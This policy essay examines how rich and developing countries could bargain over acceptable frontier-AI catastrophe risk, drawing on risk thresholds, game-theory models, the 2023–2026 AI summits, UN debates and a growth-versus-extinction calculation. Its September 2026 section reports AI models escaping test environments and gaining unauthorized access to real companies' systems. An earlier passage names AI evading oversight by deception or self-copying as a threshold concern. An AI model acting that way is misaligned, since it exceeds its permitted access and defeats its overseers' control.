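# How nations with different development stakes could agree on acceptable catastrophe risk from AI

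## What countries are bargaining over, and why they differ

At the United Nations in September 2026, Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to build stronger ones. Governments hope it will raise incomes and improve medicine and schooling, but many researchers think it could also cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. This could happen, for instance, if terrorists used it to make a biological weapon or if the systems escaped human control.

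A government that expects AI to lift its people out of poverty may accept a higher chance of catastrophe than one whose citizens already live well (the economist Charles Jones has modeled how much extinction risk people would accept in return for growth). But the catastrophe would reach both countries, whichever one took the risk. Any common limit therefore leaves some governments with less AI than they wanted, or others with more risk than they wanted.

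### What a limit on risk looks like

Accepting a risk means going ahead with something while knowing that it might end badly. Regulators in older industries publicly state the risks they accept as numbers. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies also accept risks each time they train or release a model, but they rarely give a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company safety policies, scored one company at 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

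An international agreement could also state its limit as a probability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sketches a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates and the government caps it. In that scenario, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, though both numbers are illustrative inputs rather than estimates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers having experts predict the likelihood of human extinction from unrestricted AI development over, say, 25 years. The signatories would use this prediction to decide when their agreement could safely end.

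A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that stands in for risk. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that can carry out cyberattacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. The remaining option is a cap on computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26. South Korea and China have settled on markers near 10^26, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). All four figures identify models for extra scrutiny but do not prohibit building them, though a treaty could use the same unit for a ban.

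Of these, only the probability measures what people worry about. Negotiators still use the other two because nobody can yet estimate the probability well. Koessler and colleagues give three reasons: there are few past accidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A company that would profit from a low estimate can also usually find a way to produce one. The data may be insufficient even for a single kind of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin. By contrast, regulators can test a capability, and they can forecast computing power before training starts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged governments to adopt international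 thresholds at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its proposal, *AI risk thresholds*, combined certain dangerous capabilities with an upper limit on computing power, as an interim measure.

Both substitutes, capability thresholds and limits on computing power, have weaknesses. Capability thresholds often rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) judges too vague for consistent enforcement. Companies also define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it would add, so the same model can cross one and not the other. A fixed cap on computing power permits more risk every year because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes, better data and algorithms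 get more capability out of the same number of operations.

The vagueness is useful to diplomats because two governments can both accept a threshold of 10^26 operations without agreeing on, or even discussing, what chance of catastrophe it represents. The disagreement will probably return whenever someone has to revise the threshold.

### Local risk and global risk

Countries already have very different safety standards, mostly without needing to bargain over them. Under the World Trade Organization's food-safety treaty, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, each member chooses the level of protection it thinks appropriate "within its territory". The treaty notes that many members call this the "acceptable level of risk". A member may be stricter than the international standard if it has a scientific justification, and it can then refuse food that falls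 short.

Roads are a starker case. WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* (2023) puts deaths in 2021 at 21 per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 8 in high-income ones. The gap partly reflects poor countries' lack of money for safer roads, so it is not a clean measure of what people tolerate. Still, the risk from a country's roads falls mainly on people in that country. Official limits vary even more widely than death rates. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the jurisdiction. Countries can live with this 100,000-fold spread because each limit covers a particular activity in a particular place.

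Countries cannot choose different levels of risk for a global catastrophe. If one country takes a 3 percent chance of ending civilization, every other country faces that chance too, whatever its own laws allow. Someone will set this shared level of risk, with or without an agreement.

### The free driver

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) analyzes what happens when a single level applies to everyone and any one actor can raise it. Weitzman had in mind geoengineering that sprays reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. Cutting greenhouse gases is expensive, so countries wait for others to do it and too little gets done, which is the free-rider problem. Spraying particles is so cheap that one medium-sized economy could do it alone, and other countries would find it hard to undo. The danger is then too much spraying,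 which Weitzman called the "free-driver" problem.

In his model, each country *i* has a preferred level, *x_i*. If the actual level *y* is higher, each of its citizens loses λ(*y* − *x_i*); if it is lower, each loses (1 − λ)(*x_i* − *y*). The weight λ is above one half because he assumes that too much is worse than too little. Without any rules, *y* ends up at the highest *x_i*, and every other country gets more than it wanted. Applied to AI, the level is the chance of catastrophe, and the most risk-tolerant actor able to go ahead sets it for everyone.

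Weitzman's remedy is an assembly in which countries' votes are weighted by population. Raising the level takes a share λ of the votes, while lowering it takes only 1 − λ. He suggests three quarters and one quarter. If five countries of equal size prefer levels of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the level is 10 with no rule and 2 under the voting rule. It stays at 2 because only three of the five (60 percent) would vote to raise it to 3 and only one (20 percent) would vote to lower it to 1. Weitzman proves that the level which survives every such vote also has the smallest total loss. In this example, counting one citizen per country, the total loss is 3.75 at level 2 and 21.75 at level 10.

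I think the model's warning carries over to AI better than its remedy does.

 

Weitzman's model assumes that acting costs almost nothing, but frontier AI takes enormous computing power, so there are few possible drivers. It also assumes that holding back creates no costs for countries to share, but a country that gives up growth for safety will want to know who will compensate it. Weitzman leaves out payments between countries. He also concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents and that his proposal is "almost surely" naive.

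Rival states could still avoid the most reckless outcome, in which both race toward superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both fear the catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race. At levels of fear in between, both would rather pause together than race together, but each worries that the other will cheat. In that case, a treaty that lets them check on each other could lead both to pause.

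### The terms of the bargain

Suppose a planned AI system carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. A rich country would go ahead only if the chance were 1 percent or less. A poorer country, which expects to gain far more from the system, would go ahead at anything up to 5 percent. Each figure is that country's risk cutoff, the highest chance of catastrophe at which it would still prefer to go ahead. The poorer country can build the system, so without a treaty it does, and both countries face the 3 percent risk. Each side compares any offer with this no-agreement outcome.

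Now the rich country proposes a delay until better safeguards bring the chance down to 1 percent. The delay would cost the poorer country $10 billion, even after counting its own gain in safety, so it refuses. But the rich country would pay up to $25 billion to avoid the extra risk. If it gives the poorer country $15 billion, or access to AI systems worth as much, both are better off. This is a side payment, meaning money, technology or access that persuades a party to accept a limit it would otherwise refuse. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. Here it is the delay plus any payment between $10 billion and $25 billion. If the delay cost the poorer country $30 billion instead, the range would be empty. If the poorer country could not build the system at all, the rich country would get the delay without paying for it.

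### Five reasons countries differ

The cutoffs in the example were arbitrary. Real cutoffs have at least five sources, and the source matters because money can change cutoffs that come from some of them but not from others.

The most obvious difference between countries is how much they expect to gain from AI. The more a country hopes to gain, the more risk it can reasonably accept. Nigeria's statement at the UN, for example, contrasted better healthcare, farming and schools with what it called "paranoia". A side payment addresses this difference directly by making restraint worth more. If the payment is access to existing AI systems, it also delivers some of the hoped-for gains without the next dangerous step.

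Countries also differ in their discount rates, the yearly rates at which they count future costs and benefits for less than present ones. Extinction would wipe out every later generation, and a government that discounts heavily gives that loss little weight. It also gives little weight to gains that arrive late, so heavy discounting does not always favor going ahead. Governments that expect the same gains and believe the same odds can still differ in how much risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a choice between mistakenly stopping a safe system and mistakenly letting a dangerous one through, with regulators differing over which error they would rather make. A payment can outweigh these attitudes to time and risk without changing them, and a government that discounts heavily will want the money early.

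Extinction would affect every country alike, but lesser catastrophes would hurt some more than others. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce, while an attack on computer networks would do the most damage where banks and power grids depend on them. Payments can reduce exposure to these harms, for example by funding vaccines or network defenses. But a better-protected country has less to fear, so it may become more willing to take the risk.

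The remaining difference is over how likely the catastrophe is. Experts disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Governments can disagree just as honestly. Only evidence can settle this disagreement, whether it comes from shared tests, joint scientific assessments or, at worst, an accident. Payments can persuade a government that thinks the danger is imaginary to comply, but they don't change its opinion, and it has good reason to resume work when they stop.

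It is hard for negotiators to tell these sources of disagreement apart. A government that is privately worried may play down the danger to win larger concessions, much as a company may understate its risk to get under a threshold.

### Countries that build and countries that use

Most countries could not act on a high risk cutoff even if they had one. Computing power and skilled researchers are so concentrated that Roussel and his co-authors thought two players enough for their model. A country that only uses frontier AI cannot be the free driver, however much risk it would tolerate. It bears the danger that builders create, and its share of the gains depends on the terms of access they offer. This dependence lay behind Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports its foreign minister's fear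 that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the rest back. Countries that only use frontier AI have some leverage, since they can stay out of an agreement, buy from a builder outside it, or, like the Democratic Republic of the Congo with its cobalt, raise the industry's need for their minerals in negotiations.

A country's income does not determine whether it builds frontier AI. China presents itself as a developing country in international negotiations, yet it builds frontier systems. GCSP notes that China has also published its own frameworks for frontier risks. A treaty under which rich countries pay poorer ones could make China a recipient, even though its decisions help set the level of risk for everyone else. Most rich countries build no frontier systems, so they have little development to stop. India wants to develop its own models, so a limit may come to require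 the consent of more countries.

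## The dispute over frontier AI limits, 2023 to 2026

In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out common risk thresholds for frontier AI, the levels of risk above which developers must add safeguards or stop development or release. They hoped to have proposals ready by February 2025, but neither of the next two summits took up the work. Governments returned to thresholds in September 2026, after AI systems had escaped test environments and broken into real companies' computers. By then they were arguing as much about who would control the technology as about its dangers.

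### The promise made at Seoul

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries with relatively advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 29 signatories of the closing declaration, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not discuss how much risk of such harm would be acceptable.

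Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit went further six months later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier systems "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their examples included a model's ability to help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

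The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented work on thresholds as a commitment by 27 nations. The ministers themselves used softer wording, saying that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, with the "ambition" of having proposals before the next summit, in France.

A completed set of Seoul thresholds would have defined where a risk becomes severe, so governments would have known when to demand safeguards. Countries with different risk cutoffs would still have disagreed on the hardest question, which is how much danger to tolerate once the safeguards are in place.

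India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed, so the idea of a threshold had support among developing countries from the start. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement. The ministers also agreed that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably" and spoke of joint research and training with developing countries, but they attached no money to this. They also did not make their promises on safety and development depend on each other.

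### Paris and New Delhi

France opened the next summit, in February 2025, to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Macron wanted to talk about adopting AI and investing in it, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. According to CSIS, the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, but proposed no thresholds. It also said that "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies", a principle that fits poorly with a common limit. Its concrete plans were a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

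Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the statement at the 2025 Paris AI summit. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and DW (2025) reported that Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. A British spokesperson said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security.

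Developing countries were therefore not to blame for the loss of the Seoul promise. A rich host had shifted the agenda away from it, and the strongest opposition to regulation came from the country with the leading AI companies. The companies kept part of the Seoul agenda going, though in practice each was setting its own limits. Several had signed a separate safety commitment in Seoul, and CSIS found that many had complied by the time of the Paris summit, though none presented its safety framework there.

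India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and focused it on access. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed the declaration at the time. India's foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States and China are both on the list.

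The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration covers affordable computing resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. On security, its signatories recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, which does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "threshold".

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | What the text contains on limits |
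|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | A warning of catastrophic harm, but no limit |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 28 | Signed | Not listed | A plan to identify thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | Refused | Signed | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | Signed | Signed | Nothing |

The statements with more signatories were weaker, partly because under consensus each additional government can have a sentence removed. But the number of countries cannot be the whole explanation. The Bletchley declaration had no plan for thresholds, although it had only one more signatory than the Seoul statement, which did. The Paris statement dropped that plan and still did not win American support.

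### The Geneva dialogue and the capacity fund

Meanwhile, the United Nations General Assembly had established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members, by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The participants included more than 60 ministers, the CADE project reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

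The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, opened its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by calling AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the countries of the Global South. It asked for control over national data used in training, finance for infrastructure, partnerships to build skills, and mandatory technology transfer. It also asked for support for open-source AI, rules that work together without being identical, and a real part in setting standards.

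None of the seven is about a limit on frontier development, and two would make such a limit harder to run. The Centre's phrase "interoperability, not uniformity" suits most AI regulation, but a limit on the risk of global catastrophe has to be the same for everyone. Open-source AI would make a limit harder to enforce because once people have downloaded a model, no authority can reliably recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. The South Centre still accepted that there would be safety rules, since it asked for developing countries to help write "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks".

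UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that human rights need protection throughout, and that children in particular need protection from harm. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. The four areas include neither catastrophe nor thresholds.

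Secretary-General António Guterres went to Geneva wanting more than this. Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026) reports that he called for globally harmonized rules and worried about the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies. In remarks published by the United Nations, he had also announced consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* summarizes a speech in which he asked for $3 billion to pay for skills, data and computing power so that countries are not "logged out of the AI age".

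The sum is small beside the €109 billion that France announced for itself in Paris. Countries would receive money from the fund whether or not they accepted a limit, so it is not a side payment. That makes the fund easier to support, but it can't be used to bargain for a limit.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the Geneva process cannot bind the United States or China but could help other countries adopt compatible rules. As a starting point for 2027, Costa Rica proposed shared terms, comparable risk classifications and incident reports that regulators in different countries can exchange. These steps are more modest than a treaty on extinction risk, but governments that classify the same incident differently will struggle to agree that a system has crossed a threshold.

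### September 2026

A series of security failures changed the mood over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up. According to the article, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

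China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposals within days as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India, met in New Delhi that month. According to MK, their declaration called for access, safety, security and cooperation, with particular attention to the Global South, but not for restraint on frontier development. President Xi proposed joint work on open-source AI and language models. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) described the hope behind this position as leapfrogging entire stages of technological development.

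China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Chatham House treats it as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping. Developing countries may therefore have two sponsors to choose from. Geo News reports that Pakistan's foreign minister backed a China-led AI cooperation initiative during the September meetings.

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on September 21, as leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. The signatories begin with the potential of AI to improve lives and strengthen economies. They then point to systems that evade test safeguards and break into real networks, and to warnings that development may outpace the ability to manage it. They make three requests:

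- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

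If an AI system crossed one of these capability thresholds, governments would meet. The signatories do not say which capabilities count, who would measure them, or whether development would pause during the talks. They insist on acting "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but apart from help with science and evaluation, they offer no technology or money to keep the gap from widening.

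Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gives 22. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The World Bank's income groups, as they stood in mid-2025, divide the countries like this:

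| Income group | Countries whose leaders or ministers signed at launch |
|---|---|
| High (15) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates |
| Upper-middle (4) | Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle (1) | Kenya |
| Low (0) | None |

Three quarters of the signatories are rich countries, but which countries did not sign matters more. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The first two dominate frontier AI, and most of the signatories would give up little frontier development of their own under a limit. Britain stayed out in the same week that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

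Kenya and South Africa signed even though they expect large gains from AI, so such expectations do not rule out support for oversight. However, signing did not require either country to give anything up, so it is weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety.

On September 22, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Security Council met on AI the next day and heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). American representatives again rejected international controls, while Chinese representatives called for shared governance. China's position fits better with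 developing countries' demand for a voice, but it did not commit China to any particular limit.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the week's appeals but found them insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI companies, hold them liable and keep non-compliant ones out of its market. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Even countries without frontier companies could close their markets without waiting for a treaty. The pressure this created would depend on the size of the market, and a company could probably afford to lose one as small as Moldova's.

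### From the White House to Hong Kong

The United States chose voluntary commitments from its own industry. Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The audits could still produce evidence useful to other governments, if those governments get to see it.

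Amodei and Altman returned to the subject in essays on November 30. Faisal reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to secure its existing models, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei proposed requiring companies by law to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and giving an American safety body the power to block unsafe advances. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost".

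Under this plan, an American agency would decide when the world's most capable AI systems could advance, and no other country would have a vote. The plan might protect everyone from a catastrophe, but in countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan it would confirm the suspicion that a few actors intend to set the pace of AI development.

Senior Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, the South China Morning Post reported the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee. He opposed restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market, rather than company chiefs, to determine the speed of progress, under strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation.

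The positions were closer than the headlines suggested. Gao allowed for restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. This capability threshold resembles the loss of oversight that ministers, without China, had described in Seoul. The panelists also agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. If he is right, a rule meant to restrict only dangerous systems would also require testing or delaying others, because nobody can tell beforehand which systems are dangerous.

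These men advise the Chinese government but do not speak for it. Still, their remarks suggest a more promising subject for negotiation than a general slowdown. American and Chinese experts might agree on a few capabilities that warrant a halt, even if they continue to disagree about how fast everything else should proceed.

Scientists, former heads of state and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on such a list of prohibited uses and behaviors by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. The September Call only asked them to explore an institution, and the next sessions come after the deadline. The UN dialogue resumes in New York on May 3, 2027, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva that June.

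### Four objections

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The speeches contain at least four separate objections, and some of the speakers did not oppose limits, although journalists often describe the debate as a split between a fearful West and a hopeful South.

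Some politicians reject the claim that AI is so dangerous. Trump, the leader of a rich country, was the most blunt, calling the concerns a "hoax". MK also sees room to doubt predictions of human extinction, but he thinks repeated break-ins justify a pause anyway. His argument matters for negotiators because a government could support a limit to keep AI agents out of its hospitals' computers, even if it doesn't believe the extinction forecast, which is the most disputed one.

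Nigeria's Vice President Kashim Shettima refused to surrender his country's future to "paranoia", but he also acknowledged that AI could serve "to wage war". Nigeria had signed the Seoul statement, and in November 2025 its president urged global ethical standards for AI, as Nairametrics' *G20* (2025) reports. Given that history, Shettima seems to have been objecting to what a country would lose by slowing down, more than siding with the skeptics. Gao Wen made the same objection in Hong Kong. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate "preemptively" and to limit the liability of companies that work with AI agents, as Jahangir and Hendrix record.

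The size of that loss is unclear. Reuters cites a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade, and an IMF estimate that it could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. A government that believed the first figure would accept far more risk than one that believed the second. Both estimates depend on local conditions, and the World Bank names electricity, connectivity and skills. A six-week delay in training a model in California does little harm to a country whose clinics lack reliable power, but a ten-year limit could do much more, especially if newer systems turn out to be cheaper as well as more capable.

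Other governments object to being excluded from rule-making. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in writing. South Africa's foreign minister asked for an African stake in the rules a few days after his president signed the September Call. These objections are compatible with strict rules, since a country could demand an equal vote and use it to support a strict threshold.

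Pakistan objects to a few gatekeepers controlling access. Even a country that helps write the rules may depend on foreign companies for computing power and models, so Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to develop its own models. MK goes further, warning that a pause could "freeze the existing hierarchy" unless it came with shared computing resources and systems in local languages. Pakistan is also worried about security, and a country that fears a rival's weapons will be slow to accept a permanent disadvantage. Its foreign minister warned against AI becoming part of an "ongoing arms race", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

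Each objection has a different remedy. Evidence can address doubts about the risk and payments can address the cost of delay, but neither would give Barbados the say it asked for. Pakistan would want guarantees of access that a foreign company or government could not easily withdraw. A treaty with a generous fund but no voting rights would leave half of these objections unaddressed.

Speakers can also use similar words for incompatible demands. Milei's warning against giving "some people" the power to limit what others create sounds like Pakistan's complaint, but he was worried about governments and wanted fewer rules. Pakistan was worried about companies as well, and wanted wider access under international rules. Meeting Milei's demand would make Pakistan's harder to satisfy.

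Only the doubts about the risk and the cost are objections to a limit itself. Among the seven governments with the most relevant speeches, Nigeria and Argentina came closest to opposing one. Barbados, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo mainly wanted influence and access, Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously, and India left itself room to build. UN speeches commit governments to little, and a government may speak of inclusion because that sounds better than refusing safety rules. Its real position will become clear only when someone offers it a seat in return for accepting a limit.

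### Which harms to measure

People also disagree about what safety means. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that developers pursuing human-level AI use the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups. If they are right, a threshold for extinction risk would apply to a speculative harm and excuse actual ones. The South Centre likewise pointed to AI's unequal effects on workers and to companies' use of national data.

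In India, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, has made a more practical criticism, calling the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", eTrade for all reported. Developing countries need help to evaluate systems, set standards for buying them and report incidents. Elaborate tests in London or San Francisco for biological weapons risks do not help a health ministry find out whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients.

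These criticisms correct the safety agenda's priorities, but they do not show that catastrophic risk is small. The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covered problems ranging from AI-generated images of child abuse to the lack of reliable ways to evaluate autonomous agents. Better evaluation would help both banks that want to use agents safely and governments that fear losing control of them.

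Supporters of limits often reply that safety and development strengthen each other. The Seoul ministers called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", and Gong's comparison with aviation illustrates this, since few people would fly if aircraft often crashed. The argument works well for products already in use. A local testing laboratory could protect patients, give hospitals the confidence to buy AI tools, and supply incident reports to an international body. The evaluation capacity that the September Call requested for every region would serve all of these purposes.

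A halt to the next generation of frontier AI would leave existing systems available, just as an aviation regulator can ground one type of aircraft while passengers travel on others. But if a withheld model could have led to a malaria vaccine two years sooner, the delay would lead to more deaths, mostly in poor countries. Whether those countries should accept that loss depends on how much danger the delay removes.

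## A calculation of how much extinction risk rich and poor countries would accept

To weigh a delay in AI against the risk of extinction, a government has to measure both in the same unit. Economists often use consumption, and ask how much of it people would give up to stay alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used this unit to calculate how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the results are useful for seeing which assumptions lead to bold or cautious choices, not as forecasts.

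Jones mentions that people in the poorest countries would take larger gambles than people in rich ones. He doesn't calculate the difference, but it can be calculated from his formula. The difference is large under one common assumption, but it disappears or even reverses under others that are about as reasonable.

### The rule

Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and also carries a probability δ that everyone dies. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c₀* to *c* = *c₀*e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*T*). Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counted as zero. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume *c* forever. Society then chooses the *T* that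 maximizes

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c₀*e^(*gT*)).

The full expression also includes population size and the weight given to future years. Both multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they cancel.

Using AI for a little longer costs δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It brings in *g* × *c* × *u′*(*c*), the extra consumption times the utility of one more unit of it. Dividing both sides by *c* × *u′*(*c*) gives the rule. AI use is worth it as long as

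δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u′*(*c*)).

The term *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured by how many years' worth of their own consumption people would give up for it. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is the sum that a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. In the United States this is around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

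Americans should therefore accept another year of AI only if the extinction risk is at most a sixth of the growth it brings. Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, so the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7 percent a year.

### What happens as people get richer

A society that starts using AI also has to decide when to stop. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. Jones uses a standard utility function:

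*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

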